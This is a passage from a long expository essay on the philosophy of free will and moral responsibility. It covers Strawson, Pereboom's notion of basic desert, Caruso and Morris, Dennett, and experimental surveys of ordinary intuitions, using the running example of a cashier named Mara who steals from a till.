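2. So she is truly responsible for the theft only if she is truly responsible for how she was, at least in certain mental respects.
3. She is truly responsible for that only if she consciously chose to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
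4. She could have made such a choice only if she already had preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. She must then be truly responsible for those as well, so she must have chosen them in the light of earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Mara is not truly responsible for the theft, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A lazy man may force himself to exercise every day until he loves it. But he does this because he already wants to love exercise, and at some point in his history there must be a want he did not choose.

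The argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. If chance partly shaped Mara's character, she is no more responsible for the chance events than for her genes. Robert Kane, a libertarian, holds that people partly make themselves through efforts of will with undetermined outcomes. Strawson asks why a person whose character improves through such an effort is not merely lucky.

He reports that only two of his students had rejected the argument in fifteen years. Compatibilists reject step 2. They think Mara is responsible for the theft if she acted without compulsion, threats and the like, however she became who she is. Strawson replies that this is a lesser kind of responsibility that could never justify sending anyone to hell.

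His reply relies heavily on the illustration. If Mara's punishment is everlasting torment, it seems reasonable to ask whether she made herself what she is from the ground up. If it is a week of the owner's resentment, hardly anyone would ask. Step 2 may seem obvious only because hell is so terrible. Strawson concedes to Sommers that in a weaker, everyday sense he and millions of others are "thoroughly morally responsible people". He comments that "we may have reached the end of argument" when he imagines an opponent who insists, without qualification, that normal adults can justly suffer punishment.

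A compatibilist who defends everyday responsibility and a skeptic who denies the heaven-and-hell kind may therefore both be right. They contradict each other only if they mean the same kind of responsibility.

### The definition becomes standard

By 2007, philosophers commonly took the link between free will and responsibility as a starting point. In their debate *Four Views on Free Will* (2007), Fischer, Kane, Pereboom and Manuel Vargas reported that philosophers have often understood free will as the power to make decisions for which people can be morally responsible. In his chapter, Vargas called something like this perhaps the dominant characterization in the history of philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), most philosophers think the concepts of free will and moral responsibility are very closely connected.

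Frankfurt's case of Jones probably helped the definition to spread. Fischer accepts that a person can be to blame for what he could not have avoided. Pereboom does too, which is unusual for an incompatibilist. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on Pereboom's 2014 book, explains that, in his view, determinism threatens free will because it would mean people are not the source of their actions in the right way. He and Fischer agree about Jones but disagree about whether Mara could deserve blame in a deterministic world. If free will is the ability to act otherwise, they have no name for the control they disagree about, but under the responsibility definition they can call it free will.

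Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, list several wordings of the definition that differ in meaning. Fischer and colleagues were reporting a tradition, and the rest of their sentence, which Caruso and Morris leave out, adds that some philosophers have thought free will necessary for moral value, originality and self-governance. Vargas (2013) called free will a term of art for "some distinctive power or capacity characteristic of morally responsible agency". A term of art need not match what ordinary people mean by it, and a capacity can be characteristic of responsible people without being necessary for responsibility. For example, most responsible people can feel guilt, but a person who cannot might still be responsible for what he does.

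The compatibilist Eddy Nahmias wrote in 2014 that philosophers should mainly be concerned with the powers or abilities that moral responsibility *requires*. He explained being responsible as potentially deserving "blame or praise, punishment or reward". This ties responsibility to desert, whereas Vargas's wording leaves open what kind of responsibility is involved. Nahmias does not specify what makes people deserve these things.

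Caruso and Morris claim that eleven other philosophers define free will in terms of responsibility. One of the eleven is van Inwagen, who since 1975 has used the term to mean the ability to act otherwise, so the definition is less widely shared than Caruso and Morris suggest.

### Basic desert

Pereboom gave his account of desert in 2001 and revised it in 2014 and 2021. In the 2014 version, a person is morally responsible for an act if it is "hers in such a way" that she would deserve blame for it on understanding it to be wrong, and praise on understanding it to be exemplary. Given that understanding, she would deserve either "just because she has performed the action".

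The words "hers in such a way" introduce the requirement of control, though Pereboom leaves open what that control consists of. The clause about understanding separates knowledge from control. In the case where Mara mistakes the money for her wages, she would deserve blame if she understood what she was doing, so on this definition she is responsible for the act but not to blame for it.

Praise has a higher threshold than blame, because the act must be exemplary, not just permissible. Mara would not deserve praise just for leaving the money in the till, though she might deserve it for making up a colleague's shortfall out of her own wages. Skeptics deny that anyone deserves praise in this sense either. Caruso and Pereboom quote Albert Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929, "I claim credit for nothing", because he believed that forces beyond anyone's control determine everything. They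 point out that we can still call Einstein an exceptionally original thinker, since that only attributes a quality to him.

The word "basic" concerns why the person deserves the response. Suppose that the owner sacks Mara and tells her angrily what he thinks of her. He could defend himself without claiming that she deserves this in the basic sense:

- It will deter the other cashiers, or help Mara to reform and make her peace with him.
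- Everyone who works in the shop could reasonably agree to a rule that thieves lose their jobs.
- She deserves it under the shop's rules, and keeping rules of this kind has better results than any alternative.

The last defence does mention desert, but that desert depends on the good that the rules do. Pereboom traces the idea to John Rawls, who in 1955 described judges and juries who consider only what an offender did, within a practice that society keeps for its good consequences. Vargas and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett defend similar views, while James Lenman and Ben Vilhauer base desert on a social contract. Mara deserves the owner's anger in the basic sense only if she deserves it solely because she knowingly took money that was not hers.

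Pereboom adapts a case from Kant to show that many people have this idea of desert. A man on an isolated island viciously murders everyone else, and his hatred is so ingrained that he cannot reform. Punishing him would do no good, and no society is left whose members could agree on rules. Many people still feel that he deserves severe punishment. The case does little to show that they are right, and Pereboom thinks they are wrong. The feeling may also carry over from ordinary murders, where punishment does protect people.

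By 2021 the definition was harsher, requiring the wrongdoer to deserve blame or punishment "in a way she would experience as painful or harmful". Pereboom adds, following Michael McKenna, that those who believe in basic desert regard such pain as good in itself. An owner who is sure that Mara deserves his anger might not believe that about her pain. The more basic desert involves, the more easily a compatibilist can reply that he never claimed people deserve blame in that sense.

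Pereboom uses basic desert to restate the traditional positions. Compatibilism becomes the view that people can and do have the control that basic desert requires, even if determinism is true. Schlick, who thought blame was for changing people's motives, was a leading compatibilist in his day but would not count as one under this definition. Caruso and Pereboom argue that the parties disagree about accountability only if it licenses anger or sanctions that people deserve in the basic sense. A skeptic can accept attributability and answerability.

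Others have taken up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* uses Pereboom's 2014 wording to define what skeptics doubt. *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a review of the 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, equates the control that basic desert requires with what Pereboom means by "free will". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the whole philosophical debate as centred on the basic desert sense of responsibility.

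Philosophers who reject skepticism also treat deserved or angry blame as central. The libertarian Randolph Clarke wrote in 2005 that a responsible person is "truly deserving" of reactive attitudes, praise or blame, and finite rewards or punishments. He distinguished this desert from the fairness of a grade and from anything that consequences could justify, so he clearly meant something like basic desert, though without infinite punishment in hell.

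Susan Wolf, a compatibilist, wrote in 2011 that nobody can understand the history of the free will debate without considering what she calls angry blame, which involves resentment, indignation, guilt and righteous anger. She claimed only that the legitimacy of such blame is "at least part of what is at stake", and the passage Caruso and Morris quote does not mention desert. Her remark supports defining free will by accountability more than it supports narrowing the definition to desert.

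### The judge in the afterlife

Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris, both incompatibilists, wrote the fullest defence of the narrowed definition. They began by admitting that nobody had made basic desert entirely clear. McKenna had complained that he had "no clear sense" of what anyone in the debate meant by desert.

Caruso and Morris explain their definition of free will with a story adapted from Strawson. An all-knowing judge, who did not create the people before him, rewards or punishes them in an afterlife, to a greater or lesser degree, according to what they did when they were alive. His sentences have no effect on how anyone acts or thinks afterwards, so they cannot deter, reform or protect anyone. Only desert could justify treating one person even slightly worse than another. Caruso and Morris define free will as the control a person would need for such treatment to be justified.

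The example of the judge avoids several problems with the example of hell. Someone might object to eternal torment because it is excessive, not because he thinks the sinner lacked control, but the judge's treatment of different people can differ only slightly. The judge knows everything, so he won't punish the innocent by mistake. He also did not create the people he judges, so nobody can shift the blame to him. People can deserve punishment in this sense even if nobody is obliged to punish them, because there may be better reasons to leave them alone.

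P. F. Strawson's followers might object that deserving blame only means being a fitting target of resentment, which need not involve punishment. Caruso and Morris reply that open blame often hurts, and that anyone who justifies the hurt as deserved is reasoning as if it were a punishment. Their reply doesn't apply to an owner who resents Mara and never shows it. They add that incompatibilists could grant that people in a deterministic world are responsible in some sense unconnected with reward and punishment. Pereboom could, but van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true nobody is responsible for anything, and he does not limit the claim to punishment.

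Caruso and Morris claim four advantages for their definition:

- It is neutral. Compatibilists, libertarians and skeptics can all accept it, because it does not settle what the control consists in.
- It captures why the debate matters in practice. The philosopher Neil Levy points out that societies justify imprisonment partly by what offenders deserve, so if nobody deserves it, much of the criminal justice system is unjust.
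- It fits ordinary usage, for which they cite experiments linking belief in free will to support for retribution.
- It explains what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about. Skeptics already accept sanctions that deter, rehabilitate or restrain offenders, so the two sides would have nothing to argue about if responsibility meant only being open to useful sanctions.

They then use the judge to challenge compatibilists. Maya lives in a deterministic universe. She deliberates about whether to steal a car and steals it, which the Big Bang and the laws of nature made inevitable. Marina lives in an almost identical universe, where she deliberates and, just as inevitably, decides not to steal. If the two universes had swapped initial conditions, Marina would have stolen the car and Maya would not have.

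Both women meet the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. Neither acts out of character or on an irresistible desire. Each has the will she wants, responds to reasons, and has the powers of reflective self-control that Wallace requires. Caruso and Morris think it would be unfair of the judge to punish Maya and reward Marina, because the factors that made the difference were outside their control.

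Compatibilists can reply that there was another difference between them, which is that Maya considered the reasons against stealing and stole anyway. The intuition that the judge would be unfair may also have little to do with determinism. If the two universes had begun in exactly the same way and a chance event in Maya's brain had tipped her decision, punishing her would seem no fairer. We may be troubled by luck, which Strawson also relies on when he answers Kane.

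Some people might also refuse to punish Maya because they think suffering that benefits nobody is always bad, even for a thief who had full control over what she did. Caruso and Morris designed the judge to remove every consideration except desert, and the design works well. But someone who thinks the judge should spare Maya may be rejecting retribution altogether, and may have no view about how much control she had.

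### Is the definition neutral?

Caruso and Morris's definition specifies what kind of responsibility the control is for, but not what the control consists in. Dennett says that people have free will, but he rejects what he calls "guilt-in-the-eyes-of-God" as firmly as any skeptic. He wants to keep talk of just deserts because he thinks punishing people as they deserve makes for a secure and civil society. Caruso and Morris make a good case that he and the skeptics differ mainly over words, but they conclude that compatibilists like Dennett are the ones who should change their wording and stop saying that people have free will.

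Semicompatibilism is a more serious counterexample. Fischer and colleagues compare the main positions in a grid by whether they take free will and moral responsibility to be compatible with determinism. Compatibilists answer yes to both, with a note that semicompatibilists "may say 'no'" about free will. Under the responsibility definition, a semicompatibilist who says no contradicts himself.

Caruso and Morris can say that Dennett is not really taking part in the main dispute, but they can hardly say the same of Fischer, whom they name as a compatibilist who would not accept Dennett's justification of punishment. Fischer could restate his position without the words "free will" and without changing its substance, so the definition doesn't prevent anyone from holding a view about control. But it does require some parties to describe their views in their opponents' terms, which makes it less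 neutral than Caruso and Morris claim.

### Does it capture what matters in practice?

Kane begins his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will* with Jane, who has just graduated from law school and must choose between a firm in Chicago and one in New York. Nobody will blame her for either choice, and a judge in the afterlife would not care which she chose. Jane still wants to know whether both futures are open to her. Kane asks what the point of deliberating would be if she did not believe they were.

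The narrowed definition applies to Jane, who may have the control that would make her deserve blame if her choice were wrong and she knew it, but she is wondering about something else. Similarly, Strawson, whose definition inspired the narrowed one, writes in *The Bounds of Freedom* that ultimate responsibility at its core has "no essential connection with moral matters". Beings with no idea of morality, facing choices that would shape their lives, could feel as strongly as we do that the choice was up to them. Vargas adds that some philosophers have worried about whether human achievements can have a special worth without free will.

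Caruso and Morris could answer that prisons matter more than Jane's career. They could also say that she has good reason to deliberate even if determinism is true, since what she does depends on her deliberation. Both replies are reasonable, but the second answers Jane's question without giving a reason to think the question has nothing to do with free will.

Caruso and Morris's point about punishment is sound but limited, because people can oppose retributive prisons without holding any view on free will. Caruso and Morris acknowledge that some do so because courts punish too harshly or convict the innocent. Their definition captures the practical importance of one question about free will, the one that bears on retribution.

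### Does it explain what the parties disagree about?

Caruso and Morris's strongest evidence that compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree mainly about desert is that many compatibilists, but presumably no incompatibilists, would accept that a person in a deterministic world could deserve retribution. This makes desert a good way to tell the two camps apart, but it does not show that desert is their main disagreement, just as two political parties can disagree about a tax without it being their main disagreement.

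Two philosophers could agree that nobody deserves anything in the basic sense, reform the prisons in the same way, and give the same answer about Maya and Marina, yet disagree about whether Alice, the prisoner in a deterministic world, is able to escape. One accepts van Inwagen's argument that she is not. The other takes the Humean view of the laws of nature and thinks that she is able to escape although she never will. They disagree about more than words, since the answer depends partly on what laws of nature are. Van Inwagen and his critics have argued about this question for half a century under the name of free will. But if free will is the control that deserved blame requires, the two philosophers agree about whether Alice has it.

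Pereboom grants that this is a real dispute too. Caruso and Morris would say that theirs is the *primary* one, relying partly on Strawson's claim that concern about moral responsibility has mainly driven the debate. That claim fits some periods and philosophers better than others. Even if it is true, it concerns responsibility in general, and McKenna's complaint suggests that people on both sides argued for years without a shared idea of desert. Basic desert does separate Pereboom from compatibilists who defend retribution, but van Inwagen's dispute with those who think that Alice can escape would remain even if everyone gave up blame.

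## 2003 to 2022: whether accountability has to involve desert

According to Caruso and Pereboom, philosophers who argue about deserved blame usually have accountability in mind. If being accountable is the same as deserving blame, the narrowed definition of free will only makes explicit what the responsibility definition already meant. But perhaps Mara can be accountable for taking the 200 euros without deserving to suffer for it. The shop's owner might be entitled to reproach her because it is fair, or because reproach does some good, and these grounds may require less control than desert does.

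### Why blame seems to need desert

Blame often hurts, and the person who blames often means it to. For Shoemaker, holding someone to account for wrongdoing is "precisely to sanction that person", whether by showing resentment, shaming her in public or doing something worse. When the owner shouts at Mara, he does more than withdraw his good will. Hurting a person on purpose needs some justification, and he is likely to say "You stole from me", which is about the theft and not about deterrence or reform. Basic desert explains how that could be enough, since the owner needs no further reason if Mara deserves the pain just because she knowingly did wrong.

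McKenna (2019), in *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert*, thinks it is too weak a reply to say that resentment simply fits a theft, as amusement fits a funny joke. Open blame is liable to harm the person blamed, even if she is guilty, so whoever blames her needs a moral justification as well as a fitting emotion.

That is a good case for thinking that accountability needs some moral ground, but it doesn't show that the ground must be desert. The owner's words don't settle the matter either, since a referee who sends a player off also mentions only the foul, though the rule exists for the sake of the game.

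### Fairness in place of desert

McKenna complained in 2009 that nobody in the debate had made clear what desert was. In 2019 he favoured a strong meaning, which Pereboom adopted from him, on which a deserving wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. McKenna also found in Wallace a justification of blame that does not depend on this claim.

Mara has the powers of reflective self-control and did wrong, so by Wallace's two conditions she cannot complain that the owner's reproach is unfair. Wallace is willing to say that such a person deserves blame, but he means only that blaming her would not be unfair. He does not conclude that her suffering would be good or that anyone has a duty to bring it about. McKenna adds that judgements of what is reasonable can be independent of desert. For example, we can see that it is unreasonable to expect a toaster to work out one's taxes, or a four-year-old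 to carry barbells up to the attic, without considering what either deserves.

McKenna argues that the free will debate could continue even if everyone gave up basic desert, because people could still dispute whether determinism would take away the reasonable opportunity that fairness requires.

Pereboom replied that a principle of fairness strong enough to justify hurting Mara would be basic desert under another name. McKenna concedes that he may be right, but suspects that fairness, unlike desert, involves comparing people. He imagines a world whose only inhabitant, Zappa, makes great works of art and also defiles some of the landscape. McKenna thinks Zappa might deserve punishment, but that it seems out of place to call the punishment fair when there is nobody to compare him with. The example is not very convincing, because if Zappa could not help defiling the landscape, punishing him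 would surely be unfair even though he was alone. McKenna has a better answer in Wallace's weaker principle, which only removes an objection to blaming Mara, so anyone who thinks that the owner also needs a positive reason to hurt her will have to find it elsewhere.

James Lenman justifies blame by appeal to a social contract. People who see someone go badly wrong sometimes think "there but for the grace of God go I", and may then be reluctant to say that she deserves what she gets. Lenman answers that people could reasonably accept the gamble of living under rules that expose wrongdoers to blame, since they value the relationships that such rules make possible. On this view Mara has lost a reasonable bet. To be accountable, she needs whatever control the parties to the contract would insist on before letting others blame them, and McKenna thinks they might insist on a lot.

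Dana Nelkin separates blame from desert in another way. She thinks blame is a fitting response to a wrongdoer, but harm is what the wrongdoer deserves. She distinguishes them because blame does not reliably harm anyone, since a culprit may shrug it off or even enjoy it. McKenna replies with the case of Sofia, who wins a race but is killed by a falling piano on her way to the podium. Sofia still deserved the prize, and Mara could likewise deserve the sting of the owner's blame even if she does not feel it. This defeats Nelkin's reason but not her distinction, which would explain why the owner can silently resent Mara without thinking that she ought to suffer. Nelkin believes that the same opportunity to avoid wrongdoing makes a person both a fitting target of blame and deserving of harm, so on her account blame and desert differ but require the same control.

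### Vargas and the cultivation of moral agency

Vargas thinks that most people believe they have libertarian free will, and that they should revise this belief without giving up responsibility. He wants to keep the "responsibility system", the norms, attitudes and practices by which people praise and blame each other. According to Caruso and Morris, he thinks the system's purpose is to make people better at noticing moral considerations and governing their conduct by them. He developed the theory in *Building Better Beings* (2013).

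This resembles Schlick's view that punishment should change people's motives, but Vargas applies the test to the practice as a whole rather than to each act of blame. The owner may reproach Mara even if she is emigrating tomorrow and will forget every word, because people become better moral agents in a society that blames thieves. On Vargas's theory, the practice does not apply to Campbell's dog, because the dog cannot respond to moral considerations, even though punishment may teach it to leave the chops alone.

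The control Mara needs is the capacity to recognize moral considerations and act on them. Vargas holds that this capacity depends on the setting as well as the person. Mara might have it when she is alone in a quiet shop but lack it when her brother is shouting at her. Whether she has it depends on how she would respond in situations like the actual one, so she could have it even if determinism is true.

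A practice can be good for people in general and still be unjust to one of them. If the town became more scrupulous because shops ruined every thief they caught, Mara could reasonably object to being used as an example. Vargas partly answers this objection. He thinks it makes no sense to demand that someone live up to moral norms unless she can regulate her conduct by them. That protects people who lack this capacity, but Mara has it, so she can still ask why other people's moral education justifies her pain.

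Vargas thinks his account of responsibility still involves desert. Pereboom said that the debate concerned responsibility in the basic desert sense, and Vargas agreed that this was the right sense. Pereboom doubted that they meant the same thing, as Morris recounts in an essay on what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about. Vargas bases desert on the good done by the practice of holding people responsible, so it is not basic.

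### Dennett's deserved penalties

Dennett, too, defends desert within a practice that exists for the good it does. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he described free will as an evolved human ability to foresee the consequences of actions and adjust them accordingly. He thinks it is a human creation, as real as money or music. In his review of the American philosopher Bruce Waller's book *Against Moral Responsibility* (2012), Dennett explains how people with this ability can deserve punishment.

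Someone who signs a contract with a penalty clause and then fails to deliver owes the penalty. If he refuses to pay, the state may eventually take the money by force or imprison him. Dennett argues that the signer accepted this threat when he signed, because contracts are possible only when backed by it. He thinks the arrangement is a wonderful bargain, since nobody would want to live in a world without promises. The example is limited because people don't choose to be born into a society that punishes theft, as they choose to sign a contract. Dennett answers that morality is like baseball. Anyone may refuse to play or propose better rules, but a person who wants the benefits of the game must accept its penalties.

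Waller had objected that blame is unfair because people start life with unequal capacities for self-control. Dennett replies that a rule can be fair even if it draws an arbitrary line. A ball that travels 350 feet may be a home run while one that travels 348 feet is an easy catch. Many places let people drive at sixteen, though some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than some adults. In the same way, society counts a person as responsible once she reaches a certain level of competence, however much luck she needed to get there.

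So Mara deserves to lose her job much as a footballer deserves a red card. She is competent, she agreed to look after the till and she knew what happens to cashiers who steal. The owner can sack her for the theft without considering whether it will do any good, because that question arises when choosing the rules. To deserve the sacking, she needs ordinary adult self-control.

In Caruso and Dennett's *Just Deserts* (2021), Dennett gives the example of someone who makes him a promise, lets him make plans that depend on it, and then breaks it without excuse. His blame is backward-looking, because he blames the person for what they did. If this isn't basic desert, he says, "then so much the worse for basic desert". Caruso accepts that self-control is real, and that there is an important difference between a normal adult and someone with Alzheimer's disease. But he thinks Mara cannot deserve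 blame in a purely backward-looking sense, because the reasons that moved her, and the character that made them move her, ultimately came from factors beyond her control.

Dennett answers that Caruso confuses control with causation. To control Mara, something must monitor what she does and adjust its interventions. Her brother can do this, but past events such as the Big Bang cannot.

The distinction is sound, but it is less clear that desert depends on it. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, tests this with the case of Plum, who is deciding whether to kill White. Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to do it. Plum approves of the desire he acts on, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve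 blame. He then describes a series of cases that gradually become more like ordinary life in a deterministic world, and challenges compatibilists to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible.

Dennett can point to the place where the neuroscientists drop out, since from then on nobody controls Plum. But suppose a freak burst of radio noise had affected Plum's brain exactly as the button did. Nobody would have controlled him, yet it is hard to believe that he would deserve to suffer any more than he did when the button was pressed. Dennett might reply that a sudden interference with Plum's normal reasoning makes him less competent, whatever caused it. That is plausible, but it makes desert depend on competence, so the difference between control and causation does little to answer Caruso.

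### Whether a useful penalty can be deserved

Dennett, like Caruso, rejects retribution, so Caruso asks what they disagree about. Both would allow a court to fine Mara to deter others. Pereboom argues that the responses Dennett and Vargas call deserved are really incentives, and that mere incentives are not deserved.

This objection seems too quick, and Pereboom gives the reply to it in his foreword to *Just Deserts*. It seems legitimate to say that a player deserves the penalty for a foul, even though the rule exists because it makes the sport work better. Judges like those Rawls described could likewise regard the sentences they impose as deserved, even though the system exists for safety. The people who design the rules can see a penalty as an incentive, while those who apply them see the same penalty as deserved.

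Tom Clark, who runs the website that published Dennett's review, raises a different worry in *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*. He says that the phrase "just deserts" strongly suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself, which Dennett doesn't believe, and so misleads people about why Dennett wants to punish. Dennett answers that "punitive" does not mean "retributive". He thinks punishment is as necessary to civilization as food and water are to life. If he could show that, he would have justified punishing Mara, but he would not have answered Clark's objection to the phrase, because an owner who hears that Mara got her just deserts may well conclude that her suffering is good in itself.

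Dennett also has a practical argument for keeping desert. A person who deserves a certain punishment can serve it and go free. If society detains people only until they are safe to release, somebody has to judge when that is, and the judgement is as uncertain as any judgement about the past. Dennett thinks few people would choose indefinite treatment over a fixed sentence. Skeptics can accept this point, since they can set an upper limit on detention for the sake of liberty without claiming that anyone deserves to be detained that long.

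In 2003, Dennett granted that a skeptic who accepted his moral outlook would hold a position "only terminologically different from compatibilism". In his foreword, Pereboom finds Dennett and Caruso close on the basic questions. They disagree about how to treat criminals, but Pereboom is not sure that desert is the reason.

### Pereboom's blame without resentment

Pereboom goes further than Dennett and drops desert altogether. He keeps blame but understands it as moral protest, so to blame Mara is to protest against what one takes to be her immoral conduct. Three considerations can justify the protest: people's right to protect themselves from wrongdoing, the value of reconciliation with the wrongdoer, and the value of improving her character.

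In *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, Björnsson and Pereboom (2014) describe what such a conversation could involve. The owner may ask Mara why she decided to take the money and whether she thought it was right. If her answers are poor, he may ask her to think about what the theft shows about her intentions and character, demand an apology and ask her to change. All of this could hurt Mara, but none of it depends on her deserving to be hurt.

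The three considerations also set limits. The owner can take back her key to the till to protect himself. If she has already repented and reformed, he has little reason to reproach her for the sake of protection or moral improvement, though a frank complaint may still help them make peace. Pereboom would let a court fine her to deter others, provided that she could still live reasonably well, and he thinks that short prison terms may be acceptable on the same ground. He would reserve longer detention for dangerous people, and he compares it to quarantine, which can be legitimate although nobody is to blame for catching a disease. The state may do no more harm than protection requires, and must try to rehabilitate the people it detains.

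This requires only modest control. Mara must be able to understand the protest, consider reasons and change in response to them, and determinism allows that. Even Plum could come to see what was wrong with his reasoning. Pereboom concludes that people lack free will but remain responsible in a forward-looking sense. The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson doubts that the two kinds of responsibility require different control. In *Accountability, Answerability and Freedom* (2016), she considers three reasons for thinking that deserved blame requires more freedom than moral criticism does. Desert justifies blaming and punishing people, it does not depend on consequences, and thought experiments seem to show that determinism rules it out. Jeppsson argues that one can resist all three. The first is weak by Pereboom's own standards, since the protests and fines he accepts are also unwelcome.

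Caruso and Pereboom classify this forward-looking responsibility as answerability and not as accountability, which usually licenses resentment. Yet besides asking for reasons, Pereboom's owner makes demands, protests when Mara fails to meet them, and may support a fine. He lacks only resentment and the thought that she deserves to suffer. Whether this is still accountability, with one part removed, depends on how central resentment is. P. F. Strawson thought that making the moral demand is being prone to resentment, so on his view what remains would not be accountability.

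### If other kinds of responsibility counted

The main argument for including basic desert in the definition of free will appears in Björnsson and Pereboom's reply to Nahmias, who had said that most philosophers are compatibilists. Björnsson and Pereboom answer that some people call themselves compatibilists only because determinism leaves room for responsibility that does not involve basic desert. If that counts, "virtually everyone is a compatibilist", so the label no longer marks the main division in the debate. Pereboom's later reply to Dennett applies this argument to the 2009 survey, in which about 12 percent of the philosophers denied that people have free will. If free will did not require basic desert, hardly anyone should deny it. After a quarter of a century in the field, Pereboom could think of no clear example of someone who would, and he would have to call himself a compatibilist.

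This is a good argument against letting every kind of responsibility count, since nobody thinks that determinism would prevent Mara from answering questions. It is much weaker against letting accountability count, if accountability includes being a fair target of resentment. Pereboom leaves resentment out of the blame he accepts, so he would still count as a skeptic, and so would Caruso if he rejects resentment too. Dennett would count as a compatibilist, as he says he is. McKenna's discussion of fairness shows that people who never mention basic desert can still disagree about whether determinism would make accountability unfair. The argument therefore supports excluding the less demanding kinds of responsibility, but not excluding everything except basic desert.

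Dennett objects that the narrower definition settles a question by stipulation. Waller had adopted Clarke's account of desert, which excludes any justification based on consequences, and Dennett observes that this disqualifies his own theory before anyone has examined it. Pereboom takes the objection seriously in his foreword. He asks whether we want a definition on which everyone who rejects basic desert denies free will, and points out that people often keep a concept while revising their account of it. Chemists, for instance, still speak of atoms, though the word once meant something indivisible.

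Stephen Morris, who had defended the narrowed definition with Caruso, later argued that skeptics are inconsistent about such revisions. In *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic*, Morris (2023) argues that they insist on the ordinary meaning of "free will" when Vargas wants to revise it, but depart from the ordinary meaning of "morally wrong" when they say that theft is wrong and that no thief deserves punishment. He thinks they must permit both revisions or give up moral language. This is a difficulty for skeptics who rely on ordinary meanings, but not for Björnsson and Pereboom's argument, which concerns where the parties disagree and does not depend on the ordinary meaning of "free will".

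McKenna saw a further danger in tying free will to basic desert. If suffering is never good in itself, even for the guilty, nobody deserves anything in the basic sense, as McKenna understands it, however much control people have. There would then be no point in asking what control basic desert requires.

Someone who wants a single definition of free will therefore has good reason to define it as the control that accountability requires, including accountability that involves resentment, and to treat basic desert as one theory of what makes accountability legitimate. The drawback is that these theories differ in how much control they require, so "Mara has free will" will mean little until the speaker explains why the owner may resent her. In a discussion of retributive punishment, which requires desert, "the control that basic desert requires" is clearer than "free will."

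## 2005 to 2025: what ordinary people mean by free will

Caruso and Morris claim that fitting ordinary usage is one of the four advantages of their definition. Experiments can test this. Any version of the responsibility definition treats free will as the control that accountability requires, so anyone who holds Mara accountable for taking the 200 euros should agree that she had free will regarding the theft. The reverse doesn't follow, since someone who thinks she had free will may still excuse her, for example because she mistook the money for her wages. The definition therefore fits ordinary usage badly if people often call someone responsible but deny that she had free will.

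Compatibilists and incompatibilists had each long claimed to have common sense on their side, and in the 2000s some philosophers began running surveys to find out who was right. Few of these experiments set out to study what ordinary people mean by free will.

### The supercomputer and the twins

Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues (2005) asked undergraduates who had never studied free will to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most of the students thought this impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose it anyway. Seventy-six percent said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In another group, 83 percent said he was morally blameworthy. In a version where Jeremy saves a child instead, 88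 percent thought he deserved praise.

Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions*, point out that predicting an act is different from determining it, and that people may think a computer could predict even an undetermined choice. Nahmias and his colleagues avoided this problem by using another story without a computer. Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, who grows up to value money above all else, and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney, who grows up to value honesty. Sixty percent of participants thought Fred deserved blame for a wrong he did, and 64 percent thought Barney deserved praise for doing right.

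Nahmias and his colleagues concluded that most people are natural compatibilists. They added that the similar answers about Jeremy's free will and his blame fit the philosophers' view that the two are closely related. The similarity is weak evidence for that view, because different students answered the two questions. Most of them would presumably also have agreed that Jeremy robbed the bank on purpose and broke the law, but that wouldn't show what "free will" means.

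### Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. More than 90 percent of the students said that our universe is more like B.

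The researchers then asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent answered no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and three children by burning down their house so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 percent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. In a shorter version, where Bill stabs his family, 50 percent said so, compared with the 14 percent who thought full responsibility was possible when asked the abstract question.

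Nichols and Knobe suggested that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but that strong emotion can lead them to judgments that contradict it. They thought this might happen to readers of Watson's essay on Robert Harris. In a further experiment, when the universe was deterministic, 64 percent of participants held a rapist responsible, but only 23 percent held a tax cheat responsible. When the universe was indeterministic, about nine in ten held each man responsible.

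Later work has cast doubt on this explanation. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that the rape story is more specific than the tax fraud story, as well as more upsetting. Inarimori and colleagues report that patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion still gave compatibilist answers about concrete cases, and that a meta-analysis of 30 studies found only a small effect of emotion. The gap between abstract and concrete questions, however, is robust. In the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia, between 63 and 75 percent of participants gave the incompatibilist answer to the abstract question, while a survey in 20 countries found mostly compatibilist answers about a murderer like Bill.

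### Bypassing

Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2010) proposed that people who deny responsibility in these stories misunderstand determinism, thinking that if the past settles what Mara does, her beliefs, desires and decisions have no part in it. Determinism doesn't imply this, since her decision could be one of the causes of what she does.

To test the idea, Nahmias and Murray used the universes of Nichols and Knobe and their own story, in which a universe starts again and again from the same conditions and Jill steals the same necklace every time. Participants rated statements about free will, responsibility and blame on a six-point scale. They also rated statements about bypassing, such as that what people want has no effect on what they do. The more they agreed with these statements, the less free will and responsibility they ascribed, with a correlation of about −0.73. Participants also agreed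 more with the bypassing statements when the stories were abstract than when they were concrete.

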